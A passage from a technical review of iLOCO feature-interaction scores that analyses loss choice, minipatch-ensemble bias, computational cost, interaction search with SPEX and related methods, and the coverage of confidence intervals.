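where the subscripts list the features we leave out. Each $G$ is highest at 1/2, where the class is most uncertain. For zero-one error, however, the curve consists of two straight lines that meet at 1/2. Leaving out a feature replaces several probabilities with their average, and on a straight line this does not change the average loss. A feature therefore has a cost only if it can move the probability from one side of 1/2 to the other.

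Because of this kink, zero-one error can give a negative score even to independent features with additive effects. Suppose the probability is 0.2 when both bits are 0, and each bit adds 0.3. The log-odds are −1.39, 0, 0 and 1.39, so the target is also additive on that scale. The zero-one error is 0.35 for the full model, 0.35 for a model with only one bit, and 0.5 for a model with neither. The score is 0 + 0 − 0.15 = −0.15, which Allen would read as a sign of correlated features.

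Log loss has a different problem. The previous section showed that for two independent features and no others, its score is the mutual information $I(X_1; X_2 \mid Y)$ between the features within the classes. This is zero only if the features are independent within each class. With two classes, independence within each class implies

$$P(x_1, x_2) - P(x_1)P(x_2) = \pi(1-\pi)\,\big[P(x_1 \mid 1) - P(x_1 \mid 0)\big]\big[P(x_2 \mid 1) - P(x_2 \mid 0)\big],$$

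where $\pi$ is the overall probability of class 1. The left side is zero because the features are independent, so one of the brackets has to be zero for all values of its feature. That feature then has the same distribution in both classes and carries no information about the class on its own. It follows that any two independent features that are each informative on their own have a positive log-loss score, even if their effects are additive in probability, in log-odds or in both. In the example with probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, the score is 0.005.

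| Measure for a pair | Majority of three bits | Probability 0.7 or 0.9 by XOR | Probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iLOCO, zero-one error | 0.25 | 0 | −0.15 |
| iLOCO, squared error | 0.0625 | 0.01 | 0 |
| iLOCO, log loss | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| $H^2$ on the probability scale | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Squared error is the best default for a classifier that outputs probabilities. With independent features and accurate models, its score is never negative, and it is zero only when the two features do not interact on the probability scale. Zero-one error makes sense if only the decision matters, but a score of zero is then weak evidence about how the model works. The choice of loss also matters for single features. *AICO* (2025), which proposes significance tests for features, warns that it can change both the scores and the ranking.

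No choice of loss makes iLOCO measure interaction in log-odds. To test for interaction on that scale, we can adapt the approach of Sorokina and colleagues. We would train one model without restrictions and another whose log-odds are a sum of one function without feature $j$ and one without feature $k$, and then compare their log losses. If the log-odds are additive in the two features, the restriction does not increase the log loss. When the question is about the fitted model, the H-statistic of the log-odds is an alternative that takes less computation.

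### One minus the probability of the true class

With this error, the score of two independent features is twice the superset variance of the probability function, as the earlier row-by-row argument showed. A shorter derivation also covers larger groups and correlated features.

Take a model that predicts the true probability $\mu_C$ for its features. Class 1 occurs with probability $\mu_C$ and costs $1 - \mu_C$. Class 0 occurs with probability $1 - \mu_C$ and costs $\mu_C$. The expected error is therefore

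$$\mu_C(1-\mu_C) + (1-\mu_C)\mu_C = 2\mu_C(1-\mu_C).$$

The expected squared error is

$$\mu_C(1-\mu_C)^2 + (1-\mu_C)\mu_C^2 = \mu_C(1-\mu_C),$$

which is exactly half as much. Since this is true for every set of features, all the left-out error differences double, and so does the iLOCO score of a group of any size. The doubling does not require independence, so the effects of correlation on squared-error scores carry over as well.

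The factor of two comes from the number of classes. With more classes, the expected error is $\sum_c p_c(1 - p_c)$, where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$, and the score is the sum of the superset variances of the class probabilities. With two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so their superset variances are equal and the sum is twice either one.

The result fails if the probabilities are wrong, even when the decisions are right. In the example with probabilities 0.7 and 0.9, the correct score is 0.02. Suppose every model is overconfident and doubles the true log-odds. It predicts 0.84 instead of 0.7, 0.99 instead of 0.9 and, when a bit is missing, 0.94 instead of 0.8. Leaving out a bit then changes the error from 0.2359 to 0.2353, so the score is −0.0006 even though the models fully represent the interaction. Squared error is much less sensitive here, and the same predictions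 give a score of 0.016 instead of the correct 0.01.

A model that minimises this error would predict only 0 or 1, for the reason given in the first section. The error then equals zero-one error and has the same defects. Anyone who uses this error should first check that the probabilities from both the full and reduced models match the observed frequencies.

### How often iLOCO finds a known interaction

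Much of the research on leave-one-out importance does not cover classifiers. Allen noted in 2025 that the original LOCO method had been studied only for regression. *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (Liu and Zheng, 2026) and *LOCO-AdaMP* (Cheng and Zheng, 2026) present later minipatch methods that also assume a continuous target. The main evidence on interactions in classifiers comes from simulations in the 2025 preprint by Little and colleagues.

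Each dataset had 500 rows and ten independent, normally distributed features. Five of the features were useful, and their coefficients varied randomly around 2. Three scenarios added different products of features to these separate effects, and a strength $s$ multiplied the product that the method was supposed to find.

| Scenario | Interaction terms | What the preprint expects for the pair (1, 2) |
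|---|---|---|
| (i) | $s\,X_1X_2$ | Success rises with $s$ |
| (ii) | $s\,X_1X_2 + X_2X_3 + X_3X_4 + X_4X_5$ | Success rises with $s$ |
| (iii) | $s\,X_1X_2X_3$ | No success at any $s$ |

In the nonlinear versions, Little and colleagues replaced each product with its hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which keeps every interaction between −1 and 1 before multiplying it by the strength. For regression, they added noise with variance 1. For classification, they used the sum as the log-odds and drew each label at random with the resulting probability.

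The experiments used three kinds of model: a random forest, a neural network, and a kernel method, which predicts from the similarity between rows. The minipatch version of iLOCO averaged 10,000 models, each trained on 100 rows and two features. The comparison included the H-statistic, Faith-Shap and iterative random forests. Iterative random forests look for features that often appear together on the branches of a forest, and the method works only with forests. A method succeeded on a dataset if it ranked the pair (1, 2) first among the 45 pairs, and each success rate covers 20 datasets.

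Both iLOCO versions outperformed the competing methods in scenarios (i) and (ii), for both nonlinear classification and nonlinear regression. Scenario (ii) is harder when $s$, the interaction strength of the pair (1, 2), is low, because three other pairs interact with a strength of 1. With perfect regression models, the pair (1, 2) should rank first only when $s$ exceeds 1.

The success rate only measures whether a method ranks the right pair first, so it would not reveal scores with the wrong sign or size for every other pair. It also gives iLOCO a slight advantage over a normalised H-statistic, because the useless features have small denominators that can produce high values of H.

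The classification labels also contain interactions that Little and colleagues did not intend. The separate effects add up in the log-odds, so every pair among the first five features interacts on the probability scale, even at $s = 0$. If all five coefficients equal 2, each of these ten pairs has a squared-error score of about 0.01, nearly a quarter of the increase in error from leaving out one of the five features. The ten pairs are tied at $s = 0$, so a perfect method would choose (1, 2) in about one dataset out of ten in scenario (i).

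This affects one of the preprint's criticisms. Faith-Shap's success rate was not always zero at $s = 0$, and Little and colleagues suggest that its scores for different pairs may not be comparable. If Faith-Shap was explaining predicted probabilities, a rate of about 10% would be correct. For the regression data, where no pair interacts at $s = 0$, chance alone gives a rate of one in 45.

### The three-way product

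The three-way product in scenario (iii) gives three pairs equal scores, so each should come first about a third of the time. The preprint, however, treats (1, 2) as a pair without an interaction.

If the true rate is one in three, the rate observed over 20 datasets has a standard error of about 0.1, so the data-splitting version's rate of about a quarter is consistent with one in three. Faith-Shap's rate was also about a quarter, and the same explanation probably applies. When Faith-Shap scores only single features and pairs, it has to divide a three-way effect among them, as it did for three-bit XOR.

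The H-statistic stayed near zero, which is correct for what it measures, because averaging the product over $X_3$ leaves no joint effect of $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the regression data. Iterative random forests also gave values near zero.

The minipatch version of iLOCO also had a rate near zero, which is very unlikely to be chance. If its true rate were one in three, it would miss in all 20 datasets about three times in 10,000. As noted earlier, an average of two-feature models cannot contain the product. But that alone would give the pair (1, 2) the same score as the other pairs of useful features, so it would still come first occasionally.

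A further effect pushes those pairs to the bottom of the ranking. Consider the regression data, with all five coefficients equal to 2 and perfect two-feature models. Each feature is in a fifth of the minipatches, so the ensemble gives it only a fifth of its true coefficient. When we leave out one feature, each of the others is in 2/9 of the remaining minipatches, and when we leave out two, in a quarter of them. The ensemble therefore predicts the other features' effects slightly better after each removal, and this improvement enters the score. The expected squared-error scores are:

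| Pair | iLOCO score from the ensemble | Correct score without a product |
|---|---|---|
| Two useful features | −0.19 | 0 |
| One useful and one useless feature | −0.02 | 0 |
| Two useless features | 0.15 | 0 |

Pairs of useless features rank first, so the pair (1, 2) should almost never do so. None of these scores depends on $s$, because a three-way product averages to zero in a model with only two of its features. The ordering is the same in classification when the error is one minus the probability of the true class. The preprint's evidence of better specificity is therefore evidence of a bias, which could mislead users. The useful pairs have negative scores, so someone who follows the preprint's interpretation would conclude that these independent features are correlated.

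The bias also delays the detection of real interactions. Any two given features appear together in only one of every 45 minipatches. In scenario (i), the product raises the score of (1, 2) by only about 4% of its variance, so the pair doesn't score above the useless pairs until $s$ reaches about 2.8 for a plain product and a little over 5 for the tanh version. These figures assume perfect two-feature models and will differ for real ones.

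Little and colleagues tested other minipatch sizes with a kernel regressor in scenario (i). They detected the pair at a lower strength with minipatches containing half the rows and half the features than with minipatches containing 10% of each. This fits the calculation, because two given features appear together in two ninths of the five-feature minipatches. But they also detected the pair consistently at $s = 5$ with the smaller size, which is harder to explain because 10% of ten features is a single feature, and an average of one-feature models is additive. Either that test used more features, or something other than the models' ability to combine $X_1$ and $X_2$ raised the score.

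### Finding the triple

The preprint also tested the three-feature score on scenario (iii), using a kernel regression model rather than a classifier. It used the minipatch version of iLOCO and raised the number of models from 10,000 to 50,000. At high strengths, the triple (1, 2, 3) had the highest score in nearly 90% of the datasets.

This result is hard to reconcile with the minipatch size of two features that the preprint gives for its simulations in general. With perfect two-feature models, all ten triples of useful features would have the same expected score, about 0.07, whatever the strength of the product. The triple (1, 2, 3) would then rank first about one time in ten. More minipatches reduce the random error of the average but cannot add a term that none of the models contains. The experiment probably used larger minipatches, and a replication should use at least three features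 in each one. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* gives the equivalent requirement for trees, that an interaction of $l$ features needs rules with at least $l$ conditions.

Detection can be inefficient even when minipatches have enough features to make it possible. Liu and Zheng point out that an interaction contributes only when its features fall into the same minipatch. In their simulations, each feature starts with a 12% chance of inclusion, so two particular features are together in about 1.4% of minipatches and three in less than 0.2%. Cheng and Zheng add that many small minipatches may contain no useful feature, which weakens the ensemble's predictions. In the iLOCO simulations, 10 of the 45 possible pairs of features contained no useful feature.

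Both papers remedy this by computing the LOCO value of each feature after a first round of training and including features with high values more often in the next round. Liu and Zheng cap the chance of inclusion at 80%, so two features at the cap appear together in 64% of minipatches, and three in 51%. Liu and Zheng prove that, under their assumptions, the method selects two features that matter only through their interaction with each other. The interaction has to be stronger than a separate effect would need to be, because the required strength rises as the features' chances of inclusion fall.

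The proof covers one pairwise interaction among independent features, and the method selects features without identifying which of them interact. A product of three features is hardest to detect in the first round, because each feature's LOCO value depends on how often the other two are both present. At a 12% chance of inclusion, the signal is about eight times weaker than for a pair. If the signal is lost in the noise, the next round will not favor those features.

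## Computing the scores: retrained models, minipatch ensembles and cost

The direct way to compute iLOCO scores is to retrain the model without each feature and each pair of features, but the number of models grows quadratically with the number of features. Minipatch ensembles avoid most of this retraining by reusing one collection of small models. They are faster on large problems but bias the scores.

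### Counting the models

Scoring one pair of features takes four models. When we score every pair, the pairs share the full model and the models that lack a single feature, so 20 features take 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 fits instead of 4 × 190 = 760. Scoring the triples as well takes another 1,140 fits, for a total of 1,351.

| Features | Fits for all pairs | Fits for all pairs and triples |
|---|---|---|
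| 10 | 56 | 176 |
| 20 | 211 | 1,351 |
| 100 | 5,051 | 166,751 |
| 500 | 125,251 | 20,833,751 |

Retuning multiplies these numbers. If we choose among ten settings by five-fold cross-validation for every reduced model, 211 fits become more than 10,000.

A simple bound can eliminate many of the pair fits. With the best possible models, leaving out two features raises the error at least as much as leaving out either one, so a pair's score is never higher than the smaller of the two error differences from leaving out each feature alone. This holds for any loss and for correlated features. With 20 features, we can therefore fit the full model and the 20 leave-one-out models first, then skip every pair that includes a feature whose removal doesn't raise the error. If six features remain, we test 15 pairs and need 36 fits in total instead of 211.

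This screening keeps XOR pairs, because leaving out either bit alone raises the error. It misses negative scores, such as the one for two copies of a useful feature. With fitted models, noise can also hide a small increase in error, so the cut-off should be generous.

Masking requires no extra model fits, but it still requires computing an error for each of the 211 feature sets. With 250 held-out rows and 100 background draws per row, that takes about 5 million predictions, which is quick for a small model but slow for a large one.

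### The minipatch algorithm

Luqin Gan, Lili Zheng and Genevera Allen introduced minipatch ensembles for LOCO in 2022, and Little and colleagues extended the method to pairs under the name iLOCO-MP. It has five steps:

1. Draw a minipatch of rows and features at random.
2. Train a small model on the minipatch alone, and repeat this thousands of times.
3. For each row $i$, average the predictions of all the models whose minipatch omitted row $i$. This is the full prediction for that row.
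4. Compute three more averages for the same row, using only the models that omitted row $i$ and also feature $j$, feature $k$, or both.
5. Compute the errors of the four averages, combine them into a score for the row, and take the mean over all rows.

No refitting is needed to leave out feature $j$ because some models were already trained without it. The data-splitting version (iLOCO-Split) sets aside half the data, but that is unnecessary here because each row is held-out data for every model trained without that row.

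In the preprint's main simulations, about 8,000 of the 10,000 models omit a given row, 6,400 omit the row and one given feature, and 5,000 omit the row and both features of a given pair.

Allen describes the scores as computationally free once the ensemble exists, which is nearly true for small problems. But for 500 features, 10,000 rows and 10,000 models, a direct calculation would go through the 100 million stored predictions once for each of the 124,750 pairs of features, or about $10^{13}$ steps. Fast matrix multiplication makes this manageable but doesn't eliminate the extra computation.

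Training the ensemble can also take more computation than retraining. In a case study of cocktail ratings, Little and colleagues trained 30,000 models, each on half the rows and half of the 200 ingredients. Retraining for every pair would take 20,101 fits, although each would use more data. If training time is proportional to rows times features, 10,000 minipatches with a fifth of each take as long to train as 400 models on the whole dataset. Retraining for every pair takes about 400 fits when there are 28 features. For learners whose training time grows faster than the number of rows, such as most kernel methods, minipatches become faster than retraining at a smaller number of features.

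### Scores for the ensemble only

The result applies only to the minipatch ensemble. Someone who already has a boosted-tree model cannot use the five steps on it, because it contains no collection of smaller models that lack particular features. They could build an ensemble of small boosted-tree models, but the scores would apply to that ensemble, which may predict worse than the original model and may have learned different interactions.

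*Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) makes explicit that, in the single-feature version, the quantity the method estimates depends on the training data, the type of small model, the two minipatch sizes and the other tuning choices. Two analysts who use the same data but different minipatch sizes are therefore estimating different quantities. This is not a problem for someone who plans to use the ensemble for prediction, but it is a serious one for someone who wants to learn about the features themselves.

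### How averaging biases the scores

The previous section gave the scores that an ensemble of two-feature models assigns to non-interacting pairs. Little and colleagues do not discuss the bias in these scores, but we can derive it and see how it changes with minipatch size.

As before, five of the ten independent features are useful, with a coefficient of 2 each, and the target is additive, so every pair should score zero. Each small model is a linear regression that finds the right coefficients for its two features.

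Averaging shrinks each useful feature's coefficient to 1/5 of its true value, or to 2/9 when we leave out one other feature and 1/4 when we leave out two.

| Features left out | Average coefficient of each remaining useful feature | Squared error it causes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 2.56 |
| One | 0.44 | 2.42 |
| Two | 0.50 | 2.25 |

A useful feature that we leave out causes an error of $2^2 = 4$. Apart from the noise, which cancels, the errors for a pair of useful features are:

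- with all features, 5 × 2.56 = 12.80;
- without one of them, 4 + 4 × 2.42 = 13.68;
- without both, 8 + 3 × 2.25 = 14.75.

The score is 13.68 + 13.68 − 14.75 − 12.80 = −0.19. For two useless features, the error is 5 × 2.42 = 12.10 without one and 5 × 2.25 = 11.25 without both, so the score is 12.10 + 12.10 − 11.25 − 12.80 = 0.15. A useful feature paired with a useless one scores −0.02.

Single-feature scores are distorted as well. Leaving out a useless feature lowers the ensemble's error by 0.70, and leaving out a useful one raises it by only 0.88, when the correct figure is 4. More minipatches do not help, because none of this comes from random error. The scores correctly measure how the ensemble's error changes, but they are wrong for the target.

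Larger minipatches change the bias but do not remove it. For the last column of the table, we add the interaction $X_1X_2$ to the target in which both features are useful, and assume that the small models can learn products. The correct score for this pair is 1.

| Features per minipatch | Two useful features | One useful, one useless | Two useless features | Minipatches that omit a given pair | Useful pair with the interaction |
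|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.19 | −0.02 | 0.15 | 62% | −0.15 |
| 5 | −0.37 | −0.14 | 0.09 | 22% | 0.03 |
| 8 | −0.40 | −0.36 | −0.31 | 2% | 0.45 |

The bias against useful pairs grows with the minipatch size, but the ensemble also learns much more of the interaction, because the two features appear together more often. With two features per minipatch, a strongly interacting pair scores below a pair of useless features, but with eight it scores well above every other pair. Eight is the largest possible size because a minipatch has to be able to omit both features. At that size only about one minipatch in 45 omits both, which leaves few models for the last of the four averages.

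The number of features also affects the bias. With 100 features, five of them useful, and 20 per minipatch, a useful pair scores −0.025 and a useless pair 0.001. The bias is therefore mainly a problem for small datasets, where ordinary retraining is feasible anyway.

One possible correction is to undo the shrinkage before computing the errors. In this example, we would multiply the four averages by 5, 4.5, 4.5 and 4. All the additive pairs would then score exactly zero, and the interacting pair would score 0.21, 0.69 or 0.95, depending on the minipatch size. With nonlinear models or correlated features, the right factors are unknown, so we would have to estimate them by regressing the target on each average. Rescaling would also amplify the noise in the predictions.

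### Running times

Little and colleagues timed five methods on simulated regression data. They used a kernel regressor for all of them except iterative random forests.

| Method | 250 rows, 10 features | 500 rows, 20 features | 1,000 rows, 100 features | 10,000 rows, 500 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-statistic | 285 s | 97,201 s | over 6 days | over 6 days |
| Faith-Shap | 70 s | 72,801 s | over 6 days | over 6 days |
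| Iterative random forest | 14 s | 18 s | 20 s | 77 s |
| iLOCO-Split (11 processes) | 17 s | 145 s | 738 s | 5,481 s |
| iLOCO-MP (11 processes) | 24 s | 27 s | 39 s | 194 s |

iLOCO-MP, the minipatch version, is by far the fastest method that works with any type of model, at least for 20 features or more. The running times overstate its lead, because both iLOCO versions ran on 11 processes and the others apparently on one. If all the processes were busy throughout, iLOCO-MP used about 267 seconds of computing at ten features, roughly the same as the H-statistic, and about 300 seconds at 20 features, where the H-statistic took over 300 times as long.

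The iLOCO-Split times are puzzling. Dividing them by the number of fits gives 0.69 seconds per fit at 20 features and 0.04 seconds at 500 features, although the larger dataset has 20 times as many rows. Either start-up took most of the time in the smaller runs, or the larger runs did not fit a model for every pair.

The preprint also states that the computation required for both Shapley interaction values and the H-statistic grows exponentially with the number of features. The running times for Faith-Shap fit this well. Going from 10 to 20 features multiplies the number of feature subsets by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and the running time rose by a factor of 1,037.

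For the pairwise H-statistic the statement is wrong. With $p$ features and $n$ rows, each one-feature or two-feature partial dependence takes $n^2$ predictions, so the total is

$$n^2\,\frac{p(p+1)}{2}.$$

The number of predictions grows with the square of the number of features and the square of the number of rows. Between the first two columns of the table, it rises from 3.4 million to 52.5 million, a factor of 15. Each prediction from a kernel model should also take about four times as long, because there are twice as many training rows and twice as many features to compare. The total time should therefore rise by a factor of about 60, but the measured time rose by a factor of 341. At 20 features, the software needed nearly 2 milliseconds per prediction, for a calculation with about 10,000 multiplications, so much of the 27 hours was probably software overhead.

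Analysts can also compute H from a sample of rows. With 30 rows, as Inglis and colleagues used, computing H for all pairs of 20 features takes 189,000 predictions, and for all pairs of 500 features it takes 113 million. The estimates are noisier, but the calculation does not take days. H also needs no retraining, so it often takes less computation for someone who already has a model.

### Searching for a few strong interactions in long inputs

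None of these methods is practical for a text of 1,000 words, which has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples if every word is a feature. The only option is to assume that few of them matter and search for those.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models. It explains one output at a time, so it belongs with the Shapley interaction indices and not with scores that average over a dataset. It removes words, sentences or image patches from the input, usually by replacing them with a placeholder token. It then measures the raw score of a class if the model is a classifier, or how probable its original answer remains if the model writes text. Because SPEX doesn't compare the output with a correct answer, it describes what influences the model, not what makes it accurate.

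The method treats this number as a function of which parts of the input are present, and expands it in products of +1 and −1 as in the first section. It finds the large coefficients in three steps:

1. Evaluate the model on structured groups of masks. In each group, the coefficients fall into 256 bins, and we can only see the sum of each bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one of them.
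2. Repeat each group with shifted masks, which switch certain words between present and absent. A shift reverses the sign of a coefficient if it switches an odd number of the words in that interaction. The pattern of reversals over many shifts therefore identifies the words.
3. Decode the pattern with an error-correcting code, which can recover a message even if noise has corrupted part of it. Subtract the interaction from the other bins that contain it, and repeat.

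The number of evaluations SPEX uses grows only with the logarithm of the input length. In the main experiments it was 16,128 for inputs of 8 to 11 parts and 43,008 for inputs of 974 to 1,992 parts. This is wasteful for short inputs. For example, SPEX uses 21,504 evaluations for an input with 14 parts, which has only 16,384 possible masks. Evaluating every mask would take fewer evaluations and give an exact result.

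Kang and colleagues measured how much of the variance in the model's output their explanation reproduces on new random masks. For film reviews of more than 1,000 words, it reproduced 71%, against 59% for LIME, a popular method that fits a sparse linear model without interactions. For questions about passages of 64 to 127 sentences, the figures were 63% and 53%. On short inputs, methods that list every interaction up to a given size did about equally well. In one 128-sentence example, the strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

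The random masks remove about half of the words, leaving text that nobody would write. The scores therefore measure how well the explanation predicts the model's behaviour on masked text, and the objection to unrealistic inputs applies, as it does to masking in tables. SPEX can also fail if many interactions matter at once.

### Cheaper searches with boosted trees

Running a large language model tens of thousands of times takes a lot of compute. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of evaluations about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They evaluate the model on random masks, train boosted trees to predict its output from the masks, and read the interactions off the trees, which takes no further calls to the language model. About 200 coefficients were enough to keep nearly all of the accuracy.

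This works because the interactions are usually hierarchical, meaning that when a group of words has a large coefficient, so do its smaller subgroups. For the strongest interactions in two tasks, over 80% of the subgroups with one fewer word were also among the strongest. Trees choose one split at a time, so they need the effects of smaller groups to find those of larger ones.

Part of this hierarchy probably comes from masking. If three words affect the output only when all three are present, their effect as a function of the masks is the AND of three bits, whose expansion gives equal weight to every single word, every pair and the triple. The same is true of a model that computes three-bit XOR, if masking any bit makes its output 1/2. XOR is hard for trees to learn from the values of the bits, but easier to learn from the masks. Butler and colleagues found that boosted trees do perform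 poorly on artificial functions made of five-way products without any smaller terms.

At the same accuracy, ProxySPEX was about three times as fast as SPEX when explaining a small text classifier and about five times as fast when explaining a larger model that matches images to captions. It reproduced the models' outputs about 15% to 25% better than a linear explanation without interactions.

Two of the applications are closer to leave-out errors. In one, the researchers switched off random sets of 96 attention heads in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured its accuracy on 120 history questions. This took 5,000 evaluations and about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. They then used the resulting interactions to choose which heads to remove, and the pruned model answered more new questions correctly than one pruned with a linear explanation.

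The other application used retraining, with training images in place of features. Earlier researchers had trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of 50,000 images. ProxySPEX reused these networks instead of training its own, and found groups of near-identical images that were redundant and groups of images that helped only in combination.

### Interactions in tables from a foundation model

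Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, apply the same search to tabular data. Their method, TabDistill, starts with a tabular foundation model, a network that is trained in advance on many artificial tables and can then predict on a new one without further training. To find interactions of up to three features, SPEX then masks feature values in one row at a time and records how the prediction changes. TabDistill counts how often each interaction appears across all rows and adds the most frequent ones to an additive model as extra terms.

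Finally, Jia and colleagues tested whether those terms improve the additive model's predictions, ranking nine ways of choosing interactions on 79 small datasets (1 is best). For absolute error in regression, TabDistill had an average rank of 3.5, against 4.6 for FAST, the standard method for choosing pairs, and 5.2 for RuleFit, which takes interactions from a set of rules. The advantage was largest when the additive model could have only one interaction (1.8 against 3.6 and 6.7) and had mostly disappeared at eight.

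Ranks do not show how much the error fell. Seven of the nine methods were versions of TabDistill, so a rival slightly worse than all of them would drop several places. Counting also favours interactions that appear in many rows over strong ones that appear in a few.

In a dataset of 1,538 used Fiat 500 cars, TabDistill found a three-way interaction between longitude, latitude and model type, because regional price patterns differed for sport models. FAST considers only pairs, so it could not have found this interaction. Jia and colleagues warn that the foundation model's mistakes carry over to the chosen interactions, and that the search is slow on large datasets.

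All 79 datasets had fewer than ten features, so retraining for every pair and triple would take at most 130 fits. With a foundation model, each fit only requires deleting columns and running the model again. Computing left-out errors would therefore have been practical, and they would have directly measured what the experiment was trying to improve.

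## Confidence intervals and significance tests

An iLOCO score computed from data is an estimate that would change with a different set of held-out rows, so Little and colleagues add a confidence interval to each score. The intervals are simple to compute, but users can easily mistake them for tests of whether two features interact.

### From row scores to an interval

Every held-out row has its own score. If $e_i$ is the full model's error on row $i$, and the superscripts mark the features left out, the score is

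$$h_i = e_i^{\setminus j} + e_i^{\setminus k} - e_i^{\setminus jk} - e_i.$$

The estimate is the mean of these scores, $\bar h$. Its standard error is their standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ divided by the square root of the number of rows $N$, and the interval is

$$\bar h \pm z\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt N},$$

with $z = 1.645$ for a 90% interval.

For the house prices with an interaction, exact predictions and squared error in thousands, the row scores are:

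| Location | Size | Score of the row |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Big | −6,875 |
| Good | Small | 8,125 |
| Bad | Big | 8,125 |
| Bad | Small | −6,875 |

The mean is 625, as before, but the standard deviation is 7,500. With 250 held-out houses, the standard error is 474, and a typical 90% interval runs from −155 to 1,405, which includes zero even though the prices contain no noise and the interaction is real. With about 390 houses, the interval would have an even chance of excluding zero.

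The scores vary so much because the product of the two separate effects, which averages to zero, is large for individual rows, so strong separate effects make an interaction harder to detect. In the iLOCO simulations, with perfect regression models and an interaction of strength 1, the row scores would have a standard deviation of about 8.7, and a 90% interval from 250 held-out rows would exclude zero only a little more than half the time.

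### The two coverage theorems

The theorem for iLOCO-Split, the data-splitting version, needs one main assumption. Let $\theta$ be the expected score of a new row, given the four trained models, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the row scores. If rows are independent draws from one distribution and

$$\frac{E|h - \theta|^3}{\sigma^3} \le C$$

for some constant $C$, the probability that the interval contains $\theta$ approaches the nominal level as the number of held-out rows grows. The preprint omits the absolute value signs, but its proof needs them.

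This condition rules out scores that depend on a few extreme rows. If the score is nonzero in only one row out of 1,000 and always has the same value there, the ratio is about 32, and the normal approximation needs many more rows than usual.

iLOCO-MP, the minipatch version, uses the same rows for training and evaluation, so its row scores are not independent. Its theorem needs more assumptions. Suppose there are $N$ rows and $M$ features in total, and each of $K$ minipatches has $n$ rows and $m$ features. The theorem assumes that:

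- the row scores satisfy the same kind of third-moment condition;
- the loss is Lipschitz, meaning that changing a prediction by some amount changes the loss by at most $\lambda$ times that amount;
- the predictions of any two small models for the same input differ by at most $D$;
- $n/N$ and $m/M$ stay below a constant smaller than 1, and $n$ grows more slowly than $\sigma\sqrt N/(\lambda D)$;
- $K$ is much larger than $(\lambda^2D^2N/\sigma^2 + 1)\log N$.

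The conclusion is again that coverage approaches the nominal level.

The limit on $n$ keeps the dependence between rows small. Each training row is in a fraction $n/N$ of the minipatches, and replacing it changes the prediction of each model trained on those minipatches by at most $D$, so the ensemble's prediction changes by at most $Dn/N$. If this is small enough, the row scores behave almost as if they were independent. The condition on $K$ keeps the effect of randomly choosing the minipatches small.

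The experiments do not meet the condition on $n$. In the main simulations, $n$ is 20% of $N$, so it grows faster than $\sqrt N$. The proof requires the bound on one error term, $4\lambda Dn/(\sigma\sqrt N)$, to approach zero. This bound is $18\lambda D/\sigma$ with 100 of 500 rows in each minipatch, and $57\lambda D/\sigma$ with 1,000 of 5,000. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee coverage for these minipatch sizes.

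The condition on the loss also excludes some useful choices. Log loss and zero-one error do not satisfy it, and squared error does only if outcomes and predictions are bounded. Absolute error and one minus the probability of the true class both satisfy it with $\lambda = 1$. iLOCO-Split works with any of these losses, provided the third-moment condition holds.

### What the intervals cover

The iLOCO-Split interval covers the score of the four models trained on one particular half of the data, while the iLOCO-MP interval covers the score of the minipatch ensemble trained on all the data. Neither method's coverage theorem is about the true relationship between the features and the target, so an interval can have exactly the right coverage and still exclude zero when that relationship contains no interaction.

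This can happen even with useless features. In the earlier shrinkage calculation, two useless features scored 0.15 in an ensemble of two-feature models. The row scores had a standard deviation of about 0.21, so with 500 rows the 90% interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.16. This interval correctly covers the ensemble's score, but a user who treats an interval above zero as evidence of an interaction would report one between two features that have no effect on the target.

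The choice of loss can have the same effect. *Model-Agnostic Confidence Intervals for Feature Importance* (Gan, Zheng and Allen, 2022), which introduced the minipatch intervals for single features, uses absolute error for regression. Suppose two independent normal features have coefficients of 2, the noise variance is 1 and there is no interaction. The best models have an expected absolute error of 0.80 with both features, 1.78 with one and 2.39 with neither. The score is 1.78 + 1.78 − 2.39 − 0.80 = 0.38 (calculated before rounding). It isn't zero, for the same reason that Oh's measure went wrong with root mean squared error. With enough data, the interval for this additive pair will exclude zero.

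Under some conditions the interval does describe the population. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* gives them for single features and groups. With squared error, the full and the reduced model must both approach the best possible ones, with typical prediction errors that shrink faster than $N^{-1/4}$. The same argument works for pairs, because the fitted score minus the population score equals

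$$d_{\setminus j} + d_{\setminus k} - d_{\setminus jk} - d,$$

where each $d$ is the mean squared distance between a fitted model and the best model for its features. With 10,000 rows the standard error is on the order of 0.01 if $\sigma$ is about 1, so these distances have to be well below 0.01. An ensemble whose minipatches always contain a fifth of the features can't get there, because its coefficients remain too small however many rows it has.

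Allen's 2025 talk abstract presents iLOCO as a way to "detect and test" interactions, but Gan and colleagues, who include Allen, explain why even the single-feature intervals are not yet tests. The quantity each interval covers depends on the training data, so it changes from sample to sample. A test would require knowing how the estimate behaves in the samples where that quantity is zero or negative, and the coverage theorem only describes all samples together. Testing the quantity's average over all possible training sets avoids this problem, and Gan and colleagues show that their test of that average is valid if the score varies little from one training set to the next.

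It is also unclear what score a useless feature should have. For linear models with independent features, Gan and colleagues derive a formula for the single-feature score. In the example with five useful features out of ten, the formula and the earlier shrinkage calculation both give a useless feature a negative score. Useless features also usually had negative scores in their simulations, except when features were correlated. A test of whether the single-feature score is above zero is therefore cautious. The same test for pairs may not be, because the ensemble can give two useless features a positive score.

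### Pairs with a useless feature

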